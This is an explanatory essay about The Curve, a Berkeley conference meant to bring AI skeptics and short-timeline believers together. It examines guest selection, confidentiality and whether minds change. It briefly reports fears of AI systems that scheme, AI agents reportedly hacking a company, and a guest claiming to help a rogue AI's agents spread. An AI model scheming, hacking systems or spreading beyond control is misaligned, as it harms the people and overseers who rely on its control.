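# Conferences that bring AI skeptics and short-timeline believers together

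## The disagreement over AI timelines and the conferences built around it

Since 2024, a few conferences have tried to bring together people who disagree about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world and what will happen when it does. The best documented is The Curve, held over a weekend each autumn in Berkeley, California. Its guests include engineers and executives from the leading AI companies, researchers who fear that humans will lose control of the technology, advocates who want companies to build it faster, and some academics and writers who doubt that it will change much soon. The organizers hope that spending two and a half days together will help these people understand one another better and sometimes change their minds. It is unclear whether this happens, or whether the people who change their minds end up closer to the truth.

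### How soon, and how dangerous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. A person's timeline is an estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, and a short timeline puts it within a few years. Two people who both say 2030 may be expecting quite different things, because they may have different milestones in mind. The AI Futures Project, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, tracks the arrival of an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Others mean superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything.

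*The AI safety debate is confusing* (Katie McQue, NPR, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, whereas news coverage often presents the dispute as believers against doubters. Four groups matter most at the conferences. Safety researchers work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Accelerationists want AI development to go faster or face fewer restrictions. Skeptics doubt that AI will soon be transformative. Critics of AI's present harms worry about problems such as chatbots that form relationships with children, and may have no view on AGI.

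The best-known position on the slower side is the normal technology view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society at the pace of earlier major technologies because adoption takes time. Their skepticism is milder than many people assume. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, the writer Eli Pariser reported from the 2025 edition that Kapoor and Kokotajlo both thought AI might advance rapidly in the short term. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with little human involvement. Kokotajlo's camp takes seriously the possibility that this will happen soon, while Kapoor's camp thinks it is far off, if it happens at all. That makes recursive self-improvement a plausible crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute.

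How soon AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be are separate questions. Two people might both expect AGI in 2029, but one may want to speed up because cures and economic growth would come sooner, while the other may want to slow down because nobody yet knows how to control such a system. They would disagree about nearly every AI law a legislature might pass. A skeptic would think both are planning for something that won't happen soon, but could still expect AGI in 2050 and consider it extremely dangerous.

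People who distrust each other can still find grounds for a deal if they share a timeline for AI, as a 2025 policy proposal shows. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Anton Leicht, a policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, recounted backroom talk of a "grand bargain" at that year's Curve conference. Safety advocates would get federal regulation of the most advanced models, and accelerationists would get a federal law overriding the state AI laws they detest. Leicht met few people there who would have refused the deal. Both sides saw something to trade because both expected powerful AI. The bargain offered much less to a skeptic, or to a parent campaigning for a state law on chatbots. People at a conference can therefore disagree widely about AI's dangers but largely agree on its timing, so a guest list that includes "both sides" doesn't show which of these they disagree about.

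### The Bay Area and a wider panel

The San Francisco Bay Area has a reputation for a consensus about AI that people there rarely hear challenged. Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, named it the San Francisco Consensus. In a December 2025 essay, *The San Francisco Consensus*, he attributed three beliefs to most of the people leading AI development: that ever larger models will keep driving rapid progress, that superintelligence is probably two to five years away, and that transformative AI will bring unprecedented benefits. The agreement is partly social, since these people work with one another. Schmidt remarked in 2025 that they "have all basically convinced themselves", as quoted in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki, 2025). Leicht noticed how often visitors are told that they can join a "hidden conversation" about the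 future only in the Bay Area. All this is testimony from insiders and guests, which is weaker evidence than a poll, and Schmidt's own figures vary. In the remark that Sadki quoted, the world would change in two to six years, three on average; at a December 2025 forum reported by The Harvard Crimson (2025), AI would learn on its own within four years; and in a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, San Francisco expected superintelligence in two to three years. Schmidt also conceded that wide agreement does not make a belief true, that some leading thinkers reject the consensus, and that Europeans tend to be more skeptical.

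For an outside comparison there is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the eighth wave of a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel contains AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also contains superforecasters, most of whom earned the label, by the account in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), through their accuracy in geopolitical forecasting. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026 the institute asked panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in what year they expected this if it happened. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

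- It can outperform a 90th-percentile human professional, by the standard of 2025, in every primarily non-physical occupation in all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would come to agree before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median expert's year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Since the years are conditional, the overall chances are lower than they look: half of 80% is 40% by 2050, and a quarter of 80% is 20% by 2039. (This is rough arithmetic, because it treats medians from a group as if one person had given them.)

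Schmidt's forecast of two to five years, counted from December 2025, runs to 2030, two decades before the experts' median. He was predicting superintelligence, normally a higher bar than AGI, so the gap on any single milestone would be wider. But the panel's milestone requires an affordable product that outperforms people in every desk occupation, and a majority of panelists must then agree that it does, which could happen well after a laboratory breakthrough. Questions about what panelists will agree on have caused problems before. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising its first report to correct a framing error, which the blogger titotal had analyzed in detail.

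The survey also doesn't show that the Bay Area view is wrong. It asked panelists to predict the length of software task, measured in hours of expert human work, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly matching the median forecast with most of the year left. This is a reason to suspect that the experts underestimated near-term progress, though a forecast about coding tasks is very different from a forecast about every occupation.

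Expecting AGI sooner does not have to mean being more pessimistic about AI. In the survey, superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date for AGI than experts did, yet 69.8% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public.

The institute also compared answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from the same people nine months later, using a scale of technological importance on which electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9. Experts' average expectation for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. A person who attends The Curve two years in a row and expects more from AI after the second visit may therefore reflect this general shift in opinion rather than the conference's influence.

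### Three editions of The Curve

*Open Thread 352*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, advertised the first edition of The Curve as the work of the team behind the prediction-market site Manifold, the related festival Manifest, and the charitable funding platform Manifund. Tickets cost $100 for students and $300 to $800 for others. The venue was Lighthaven, a cluster of Berkeley houses with many small meeting rooms. The organizers promised prospective sponsors 150 people working to shape the path of AI, "safety, slow down, open source, and progress advocates alike", and 220 people attended.

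Rachel Weinberg, who founded that first edition, then joined Steve Newman and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman in setting up a nonprofit to make the conference annual. Newman, an entrepreneur whose startup became Google Docs, explained the motive when he announced the Golden Gate Institute for AI in 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues had just published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in as little as three years. At about the same time, two researchers from the institute Epoch AI gave an interview titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Newman considered both groups well qualified and could not work out how their conclusions related. He thought people spend most of their time in "bubbles", among others with the same viewpoint, incentives and field, and that too little information passes between them. He proposed bringing the right people together, with preparation, and publishing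 accessible analysis of their disagreements.

The second edition, like the first, drew more people than planned. *The Curve 2025* (Golden Gate Institute for AI, 2025) invited applications for 250 places, and Pariser later put attendance at about 350. For the third, in October 2026, *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) gives only a rough figure of "a few hundred people".

| Edition | Hosts | Size | Stated aim |
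|---|---|---|---|
| November 22–24, 2024 | Manifold, Manifest and Manifund team | 150 planned, 220 attended | To "discuss, debate, learn, and collaborate" in steering AI |
| October 3–5, 2025 | Golden Gate Institute for AI and Manifund | 250 planned, about 350 attended | "How can we achieve the best outcomes from advanced AI?" |
| October 2–4, 2026 | Golden Gate Institute for AI | A few hundred attended | "How can we achieve the best outcomes from transformative AI?" |

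None of these aims is to change anyone's timeline. Timelines are one of several contentious topics in the program, alongside jobs, national security and the concentration of power. On the web page for the third edition, Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, the organizers promised a chance to "surface disagreements, build bridges, and make progress toward solutions". It would be unfair to call the event a failure just because skeptics left unconvinced. But it is still reasonable to ask whether their beliefs changed, since Newman himself cited one guest's list of changed opinions as evidence that the first edition had worked.

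Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists a mix of guests. They include Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on AI risk, along with Kapoor and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress. The list also includes Neil Chilson of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, and Joe Allen, a writer allied with Steve Bannon who opposes AI on partly religious grounds, as well as staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It shows that skeptics attended, but not what share of the guests they made up.

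Part of each recent edition has run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or where that person works. The organizers hold these sessions in a separate track so that speakers can go beyond their public positions. They record and publish some of the other sessions. In October 2026, Newsroom America's *At The Curve, Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to* (2026), summarizing a report by the newsletter Platformer, reported that several speakers had suggested limits on how intelligent future AI systems may become, but it could not name them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the idea came from a safety campaigner or from an executive whose company would have to obey the limit, a difference that changes what the suggestion means.

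Few other events since 2024 have both the same declared aim and a documented mix of guests. At a similar gathering at Stanford University on December 11, 2025, economists, technologists, investors and policymakers discussed the economics of transformative AI, but the event was held to launch the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's essay collection, *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), rather than to bring together people with opposing timelines. The Golden Gate Institute has held smaller meetings, which Newman called very successful without saying who came. Most of the evidence about whether such events work therefore comes from The Curve.

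### From the guest list to the return home

A weekend conference in Berkeley can change what people believe about AI timelines only if several things happen in order. The organizers have to admit people whose timelines differ, which is difficult when they also look for guests who expect AI to be transformative. Those guests have to talk candidly with people outside their own camp. At some point they have to argue, so that someone finds out what causes the disagreement and hears a reason to change their view. Some participants then have to change their minds and report it in a form that others can check. For the effect to reach more than a few hundred people, attendees have to tell outsiders what they heard, and the outsiders have to believe them. Finally, participants have to keep their new views after they go home, where most rejoin colleagues who still hold the old one.

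An event could complete all of these steps and still leave its guests with worse forecasts. A skeptic might arrive expecting AGI in 2050 and leave expecting it in 2032. If AGI comes in 2030, the event will have corrected a large error, but if it comes in 2055, the skeptic will have given up a good estimate to match the people around them. An exit questionnaire would record the same change either way, so it couldn't show whether the forecast had improved.

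## How invitations decide which disagreements can take place

The Curve's organizers approve each guest before that person can buy a ticket, so a skeptic and an AI company executive can argue there only if the organizers admit both and both decide to come.

### From application to ticket

In 2024, The Curve's organizers told prospective sponsors that they would invite the "vast majority" of guests. For the second edition, the Golden Gate Institute for AI said people could come by invitation or apply using a form that took two to ten minutes. It described the 2026 edition as invitation-only but also set application deadlines and suggested that people nudge their friends to apply, so applying was apparently one way to get an invitation. Anyone could also recommend a colleague. These referrals probably pull the guest list toward people the organizers and past guests already know. The organizers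 chose a group from these names that would mix "views, expertise, and spheres of influence".

Invited guests had two weeks to buy a ticket, or longer if they asked. In 2026 an individual ticket cost $450 for early buyers, $600 at the regular price and $1,200 for late buyers. Institutions paid $750 to $2,000, and supporters could pay up to $6,000. The ticket covered seven meals but not lodging. Unlike in 2024, there was no student rate, but the institute offered discounts, and occasionally travel money, to guests who could not afford the full price.

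Skeptics probably stay away because the topic doesn't interest them enough, rather than because of the fee. An AI company or a think tank can easily justify spending $1,000 to send someone who works on AI policy for a weekend. A professor who doubts that AI will matter much has to give up the same weekend to discuss something they don't expect to happen, and a discount doesn't make that discussion more interesting to them.

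Journalists go through the same application process as everyone else and wear a press badge by default, whether or not they plan to write about the event. Newsroom America's *Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to Get* (2026) described them as "a small contingent". If the organizers apply the same criteria to reporters as to other guests, a reporter who considers AI a passing fad is less likely to apply or to get in. Press coverage may therefore come mostly from writers who already took the conference's subject seriously.

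### What guests have in common

The first edition's organizers promised sponsors "safety, slow down, open source, and progress advocates alike". For 2025, the Golden Gate Institute for AI announced that all guests would expect AI to be a transformative technology, be working to shape its trajectory, be exceptional at what they do, and engage constructively in discourse. The 2026 criteria are nearly the same, except that "an openness to learning from one another" replaces constructive engagement.

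This departs less from the original promise than it seems to. The four groups in the 2024 promise disagree about what to do with powerful AI, but none consists of people who doubt it is coming. The same appeal to sponsors described the guests as people working to shape "transformative AI", so the later editions mostly made explicit an assumption already present in the first.

How much the condition excludes depends on what "transformative" means, and the institute neither defined the word nor gave a date. Read literally, the condition admits someone who expects AI to rival electricity over the next fifty years. Sayash Kapoor, who fits that description, attended, as did Gary Marcus, who has called AI "wildly overhyped". In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, the journalist Casey Newton reports that Marcus told him AI will definitely improve. In Newton's summary, Marcus thinks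 that powerful AI will arrive but that generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, is extremely unlikely to deliver it. The condition does exclude people who expect AI to be about as important as the spreadsheet, or who think the whole industry is a bubble.

The requirement that guests be working to shape AI may keep out more skeptics than the requirement about their expectations. Suppose a labor economist studies the evidence on AI, concludes that it will add little to growth, and goes back to studying immigration. The economist has an informed opinion that the conference could use, but probably won't be invited because they aren't shaping AI's trajectory. People tend not to make careers in subjects they think are unimportant, so any gathering of people who work on AI will lean toward those who think it matters a great deal, even if the organizers never ask about timelines.

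The published criteria also don't describe any test of applicants' beliefs. They may discourage skeptics from applying mainly by giving them the impression that the event is for someone else.

### The case for a shared premise

Running a conference this way makes sense. A weekend is short, and guests who had to establish in every session that AI matters would never get to discussing how to regulate it. A union president and an AI company executive who both expect large changes at work can start with the question of who should bear the burden. Leicht considered the guests of 2025 "united by a fundamental understanding of this technology" and contrasted them with the "technosceptical forces" growing outside. He thought this common ground allowed safety advocates and accelerationists to consider a deal.

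Selection can also help people talk candidly. *reflections on the curve 2025* (2025), whose author helped run the event in exchange for a place at it, credited careful curation with making guests comfortable enough to be less guarded. People from opposing camps then got to know each other, which the author guessed was the conference's most important effect. An event open to anyone would be more likely to attract hecklers, and lab employees would be more careful around them.

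These arguments are strong for a conference about what to do if powerful AI arrives soon, but much weaker for one that also examines whether it will. The Golden Gate Institute for AI lists "timelines" first among the contentious questions that The Curve is meant to address, and people left out because they don't share the premise are among the most useful to hear from on that question.

### How selection moves an average

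Choosing whom to admit can change a conference's average forecast before any discussion begins, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people who follow AI each estimate the probability of transformative AI by 2035, and 300 say 10%, 300 say 40%, and 400 say 80%. The mean is (300 × 10 + 300 × 40 + 400 × 80) / 1,000, or 47%. If the conference admits only the people who said 40% or 80%, the mean becomes (300 × 40 + 400 × 80) / 700, or about 63%.

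The same selection changes who can meet whom. In the full group, two people picked at random have a 24% chance of holding estimates of 10% and 80%. The selection reduces that chance to zero and narrows the widest possible disagreement from 70 percentage points to 40. Under a more lenient policy, which admits a third of the 10% group and everyone else, the chance of that pairing is between zero and 24%.

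| Who is admitted | People | Mean probability | Chance that a random pair holds 10% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 47% | 24% |
| One-third of the 10% group, all others | 800 | 56% | 13% |
| Only the 40% and 80% groups | 700 | 63% | 0% |

Selection also determines where discussion is likely to lead. Suppose everyone ends the weekend at the average of the people present. If all 1,000 attend, those who began at 40% rise by 7 points and those who began at 80% fall by 33. If only the 700 attend, those who began at 40% rise by 23 points and those who began at 80% fall by 17. The guests are equally open-minded in both cases, but those who began at 40% move about three times as far toward expecting transformative AI in the second. An organizer who compared answers from before and after the weekend would see these changes but miss the 16 points that selecting the guests had already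 added to the average.

The example gives no reason to treat 47% as the correct answer, since the 300 people who said 10% could be badly wrong. The Curve also doesn't ask for a probability by 2035, and someone who says 10% for that year could expect a transformation by 2060 and easily meet the criteria, so the lenient policy is probably closer to what happens. An average also counts every guest equally, but one skeptic with a good argument and a full room may matter more than thirty who say little. Leicht reported that in 2025 Kapoor took part in a three-hour session with people who expect rapid progress.

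### Who came in 2024 and 2025

Nobody has published a survey of the guests' timelines at either edition, so the evidence on the actual mix comes mostly from people who were there. Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, attended in 2024. If the idea was to make accelerationists collide with people who want to slow AI down, he wrote in Platformer, the event "came up a bit short". He found it heavy on existential dread and did not think he had heard anyone say that AI development should speed up. (He still found it very useful, and used the same article to argue against people who dismiss AI.)

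This is one reporter's recollection of a weekend with 220 guests, and he may well have missed conversations that included accelerationists. Still, the organizers had promised sponsors "progress advocates", and if many had come, he would probably have heard one argue for speed. But his remark is about how fast people wanted AI to go, so it doesn't show how many doubted that it would get far.

In Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, described the guests at the 2025 conference as "a mix of DC and SF types" and wrote, without defining AGI, that everyone there was "totally convinced that AGI is coming soon". Another attendee contrasted this description with the first edition, which had seemed to pit worriers against accelerationists. On this account, the main divide in 2025 was between people who know Washington and people who know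 the technology, who differed more in expertise than in forecasts.

Lambert's "everyone" can't be literally true, since he was an exception himself. He expected AI to take over the work of research engineers, who implement and test other people's ideas, within three to seven years. But he doubted that it would fully automate AI research in the next five to ten, and was confident that there would be no singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress. He was skeptical of recursive self-improvement, but not really of AI in general. Lambert also spent the weekend debating timelines, while the attendee who borrowed his description avoided those debates and kept coming across sessions that took slow change for granted. Guests choose which discussions to join, so two honest accounts of who attended can differ a great deal.

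The organizers' collection of comments, Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, emphasizes the variety of attendees. Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, talked one afternoon to a guest who was sure AI agents would take over education, and soon afterward to the head of a teachers' union. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation listed conservative think tankers, Hollywood actors, labor leaders and safety researchers. The organizers chose whom to ask, but there is no reason to doubt these accounts.

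People can differ in profession, politics and policy while agreeing about where the technology is going. Ross thought that those who fear AI and those who are excited by it "often start from the same set of facts". Hammond praised the conference for helping Washington policy people "see what SF technologists see". That is valuable if the technologists are right, but it also suggests that Hammond saw the policy people mainly as learners on the question of how powerful AI will become. In *We’re all behind The Curve*, Shakeel Hashim described a "vast" distance between the conference and a world "waiting for a crash", which suggests that few guests expected one.

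### The pin board

The closest thing to data on what guests believed in 2025 is a board where they could stick pins to rate AI's importance. The scale resembled the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. An 8 stood for technologies such as cars, electricity and the internet, a 9 for fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press, and a 10 for the rise of the human species. Of the dozens of pins, most were around 10, a few were above 10, a handful were at 9, and one, the lowest, was in the high 8s.

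Even that low pin wasn't a guest's answer. The person who set up the board later explained in an online comment that they had placed one starter pin each at 8, 9 and 10 to show people how to take part, and had wrongly guessed that some guests would answer lower. The average ratings from the experts and the superforecasters on the institute's panel in the summer of 2025 were both below 8. But the panelists were rating AI's impact by 2040, and the board does not seem to have had a deadline, so someone could consistently say 7.9 for 2040 and 10 for the long run.

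The board shows the views of guests who chose to place a pin, so it can't be read as a poll of the whole conference. Suppose 40 guests each placed one pin, and 35 of the 350 guests at the conference would have answered 8 or lower. If the 40 were a random sample, the chance that they included none of the 35 skeptics would be only about 1%. But if skeptics were a quarter as likely as other guests to place a pin, that chance would be about one in three. A board without low pins is therefore weak evidence against a skeptical minority of that size, unless skeptics and believers were about equally likely to place a pin.

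Guests probably weren't equally keen to answer. People with strong feelings about AI's importance have more reason to stop at a board about it. The answers were also public, so a guest who wanted to say 7 would have had to place a pin well away from the others, at an event they had come to partly to meet people. The starter pins may have made this harder, because the lowest one marked 8 as the bottom of the expected range. The result is still informative, because the person who built the board expected lower answers than the guests gave, and presumably knew the crowd fairly well. Asking every guest privately at registration would easily have settled the matter.

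### The speakers of 2026

Before the third edition, the Golden Gate Institute for AI published the names and employers of 88 speakers and promised "many more to come". The table sorts them by type of employer, using the first one listed for anyone with two.

| Type of employer | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Think tanks, advocacy groups and other nonprofits | 27 |
| Universities and academic institutes | 14 |
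| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation | 12 |
| Journalists, editors and authors | 10 |
| Federal and state government | 7 |
| Other companies and investors | 6 |
| Philanthropic funders | 4 |
| Labor unions and their institutes | 2 |
| Independent, or type of organization unclear | 6 |

About one speaker in seven came from the three leading AI companies or OpenAI's foundation, including five from Anthropic. People who study, regulate, fund or write about AI far outnumber those who build it. The speaker list includes some who are likely to care more about present harms than about AGI, such as Julianna Arnold of the group Parents RISE! and April Verrett, president of the service workers' union SEIU. The list is incomplete, since it omits Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser whom the Golden Gate Institute for AI advertised separately as a speaker.

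A person's employer is weak evidence of their timeline, so it would be unfair to label a professor a skeptic or a lab employee a believer on that basis. Published doubts are better evidence. Kapoor, Marcus and Lambert have all published theirs, in different ways. All three are on the Golden Gate Institute for AI's list of guests from the first two editions, but none is among the 88.

Most of the earlier guests are missing, not just the skeptics. The institute names 50 people from 2024 and 2025, and only nine of them are among the 88 speakers. At that rate, it is slightly more likely than not that any three particular guests would all be absent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of short timelines among the earlier guests, is also missing. The list therefore gives little reason to suspect that the organizers stopped inviting skeptics, though it also doesn't identify anyone who took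 Kapoor's or Marcus's place.

Reports from the event suggest that opinions on timelines varied little, or at least centered on very early dates. Pariser wrote that most people he spoke with in October 2026 seemed to accept a scenario in which AI agents set the research agenda at AI companies by the end of 2027. One panel started from the premise that clearly superhuman capabilities would be in use by the third quarter of that year. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that "long timelines aren't what they used to be". She estimated that it would take perhaps five to ten years to reach a "minimum viable superintelligence", an AI that can work alone for long periods, keep learning, and far outperform people at many tasks but not all. Many guests expected it sooner, so Toner was relatively cautious for the conference, though not compared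 with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

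## What informal conversation and confidentiality do

Guests at The Curve do much of their talking outside the scheduled program. For the 2026 edition, the organizer, the Golden Gate Institute for AI, encouraged guests to skip sessions when they would rather talk to someone, and promised a roster to help them find the people they most needed to meet. It also put some sessions under the Chatham House Rule so that speakers could be frank. These choices should help opponents meet and speak openly, but they also make it easier for them to avoid each other and harder for outsiders to check what anyone said.

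### Small rooms and late nights

Many of the 2025 sessions took place in rooms the size of a living room, which Pariser found personable and informal. In a room that small, a listener can interrupt to ask what the speaker means by AGI, and a speaker can admit a mistake with less embarrassment than on a stage. But a small group often contains only one side. If 35 of 350 guests were skeptics and everyone mixed at random, a guest talking with three others would find no skeptic among them about 73% of the time. An audience of 40 would almost always include at least one, though they might never get to speak.

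A roster solves this problem for guests who use it to look up their opponents. Guests can just as easily use it to find allies, funders or a future employer, and some won't use it at all. One blogger who attended in 2025 preferred to respond to opportunities as they came up, and later regretted not looking at the attendee list.

Skipping sessions lets people continue an argument that the schedule would have cut off, but it also tempts them to meet as many people as possible. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser whom the organizers quote in their publicity, said he had just had "five amazing conversations in the last hour". That is an average of at most twelve minutes each, which is long enough to find out that someone is worth talking to but probably too short to work out why two people's forecasts differ by twenty years.

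Most talks lead into office hours, where guests can question the speaker. This suits people who have a complicated objection or don't want to make it in public. After Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers spoke in 2025, participants from AI companies and civil society gave her dozens of concrete ideas about student privacy and AI safety, many of them new to her union, according to Second Thoughts. The drawback is that most of the audience doesn't hear the objections raised in office hours.

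The venue also stays open around the clock, so two people can return to an argument after dinner. One evening by a firepit, a well-known researcher told Helen Toner that he had grown more optimistic about his unconventional approach to building safe superintelligence. A change in confidence like this may take years to appear in a published paper. Late hours are less useful to guests staying across the bay or those who have to get home to their children.

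A dinner that Nathan Lambert described in Interconnects illustrates what this kind of conversation can achieve. Lambert explained to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organization Redwood Research, why he doubted that AI would soon automate AI research. Greenblatt summarized the argument back to him: better engineering tools would speed up research, but the difficulty of scaling up computing power would cancel out the gain, so progress would feel linear rather than exponential. Lambert thought this left out the complexity of the ever-growing software that AI systems need, which he expected to slow progress further.

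Lambert's forecast hardly changed over the weekend, but the dinner helped him identify what he and Greenblatt disagreed about. A reader then commented on his article that AI might be especially good at tedious engineering work. If so, it could handle much of the added complexity itself. Whether AI can do this is a far more specific question than whether AGI is near, and people could look for evidence about it.

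### Frankness and unnamed speakers

Chatham House, the London policy institute that gave the Rule its name, usually holds its own events on the record, but much of the 2026 Curve took place under the Rule, according to Pariser. The case for using it so widely is that many guests work for companies or governments with official positions on AI. Employees who contradict their employer's position under their own names may damage their careers, but if they keep their disagreement to themselves, their opponents hear only the official one.

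Some of what Pariser heard in 2026 was frank. After hearing a rival company's plan for keeping AI under control, a friend at a major AI company said it was basically the same as their own employer's. The friend thought that all the companies had a plan for the next 14 months and none had a reasonable plan for after that. A safety researcher can learn more from this than from a published safety policy, but the friend might have told Pariser the same thing without the Rule, because they were friends.

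Some people are frank on the record too. In the closing session of the 2025 edition, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was afraid of AI systems that scheme and improve themselves. The first questioner asked why he was building them, then. Clark answered that Anthropic needed to understand the dangers and make them public so that governments would regulate the technology. He also conceded that exposing harms could bring lawsuits against the company and eventually put its mission in conflict with its survival. But warning about AI is part of Anthropic's public message, so most of this was fairly safe for Clark to say. The Rule should matter more to people whose private opinions contradict what their employers say.

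The Rule also can't protect speakers from the other people in the room, who may include their regulators, competitors and future employers. At a confidential session in 2025 about the White House's AI policy, participants were careful and kept their criticism polite, according to one attendee. Chatham House says the Rule can "break down barriers", but offers no measurement of how much more people reveal under it.

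Because of this confidentiality, outsiders can't judge the claims they hear about afterward. In 2025 a senior official told Pariser's session that AI was writing 90% of the code at one of the leading companies and that automated agents were already replacing some entry-level technical staff. Another person called this "a bit of a canard", saying the jobs were rigid and well specified and the company knew better than anyone how to adapt its models to them. Both could be right, because a company might automate most of its own coding and still misjudge how easily other businesses could do the same. Pariser named neither person, nor the company, so readers can't check how anyone calculated the 90% or how the critic knew what the jobs were like.

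The speaker's employer is sometimes the most important detail in a report. Pariser reported in 2026 that the leader of an AI company had become much more worried about losing control of AI after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. If this leader works at OpenAI, the remark is a striking admission about his own company's systems, but if he works for a competitor, he also has a commercial reason to make it.

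The calls at the same conference for a limit on AI's intelligence raise a similar problem. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, found it newsworthy that speakers seemed to agree on the idea. They gave few details, so Newton turned to executives' public remarks to work out what a limit might involve. Newton also suggested that airing the idea in friendly company might preview a more public debate. Confidentiality helps here by letting people try out a proposal before they have to defend it.

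Reporters can recover some of the lost information afterward by asking speakers for permission to name them. Pariser invited anyone who wanted credit for a remark to get in touch. This takes little effort, although the people who risk the most by being named will probably decline.

### Two impressions of one weekend

Lambert thought everyone at the 2025 conference expected AGI soon. People there had also begun to treat the sequence of events in the *AI 2027* scenario as a standard, Lambert noticed, and argued about when each step would come rather than whether it would. The blogger who hadn't looked at the list of attendees got nearly the opposite impression. People in the sessions on jobs, privacy, economic growth and the health of democracy seemed to assume, without saying so, that AI would stop improving not far above its current level.

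Free choice of sessions can produce a gap this wide even at a fairly balanced conference. Suppose 200 guests expect rapid change and 150 expect slow change. They can spend an afternoon on timelines or on AI's effects on society, and 80% of each group chooses the subject that fits its expectations.

| Where guests spend the afternoon | Expect rapid change | Expect slow change | Share expecting rapid change |
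|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 160 | 30 | 84% |
| Effects on society | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| Whole conference | 200 | 150 | 57% |

Organizers could admit equal numbers of skeptics and short-timeline believers and still get two fairly one-sided conferences if the groups choose different sessions. If guests mixed at random, about half of all pairs would contain one person from each group. But if most believers attend the timelines sessions and most skeptics attend the others, a guest who talks to someone at random in the same set of sessions would meet a person from the other group only about a third of the time. A visitor to the timelines sessions would conclude that nearly everyone expects rapid change, while a visitor to the others would think that few people do.

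The numbers are invented, and part of the contrast may have a simpler explanation. A speaker on privacy can expect AGI by 2030 and still spend an hour on the chatbots of 2025, because those are collecting people's data now. The blogger inferred speakers' beliefs from what they left out. Lambert heard people state their forecasts, but most of them were guests who had chosen to discuss timelines.

Curiosity can draw guests to people they disagree with, at least when those people are famous or exotic enough. Pariser reported that the most crowded session of 2025 was an interview with Joe Allen, whose religious opposition to AI put him about as far from the typical guest as anyone on the program. An economist who expects AI to add half a percentage point to annual growth is less of an attraction, but might be more useful to someone who expects AGI in three years.

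Organizers could reduce the sorting by scheduling some sessions at times when no others are running, or by asking every speaker to start by stating what they assume about AI progress. Stating these assumptions would take thirty seconds per talk and let the audience object to them as well as to the conclusions.

### Disagreements that stayed polite

Firsthand accounts give good evidence that people at The Curve get along. The attendee who helped run the 2025 event, and who spent the nights socializing, thought guests had let their guard down. They made many new contacts and learned that policy people knew far more about AI than their slow-moving proposals had suggested. The blogger hardly ever heard anyone call an opponent evil. Leicht found few guests tempted to take cheap shots, even on a subject as heated as chatbots and child safety.

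But people can get along by not raising what divides them. One guest in 2025 said they worked for a rogue AI and were building technology to help autonomous agents spread. To many of the safety researchers present, this should have sounded like work toward the disaster they were trying to prevent. The guest reported that people reacted with "polite confusion". After reading the guest's account, the blogger concluded that some strong disagreements at the conference had gone undiscussed. An online commenter suggested it would have been better to ask the guest why, ask for the reasons behind those reasons, and then argue.

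The blogger also avoided an argument. In a conversation among four people, someone proposed changing the subject to AI timelines. The blogger objected, the others overruled the objection, and after a while the blogger walked away. This is reasonable for someone who has had the same argument many times and would rather discuss policy. An event built around free conversation allows it, but the people who stayed couldn't find out whether the blogger had an answer to their best argument.

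Friendliness did not remove all suspicion. Leicht wrote that "distrust runs deep" between the camps. Many of their members had fought each other over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and they wondered whether the other side would honor a deal, or whether they might get more by outmaneuvering their opponents.

### What research on contact measures

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between opposing groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, share goals, cooperate, and have the support of authorities or custom. The Curve comes fairly close to these conditions, though equal status is doubtful when one guest runs a company that another wants to regulate.

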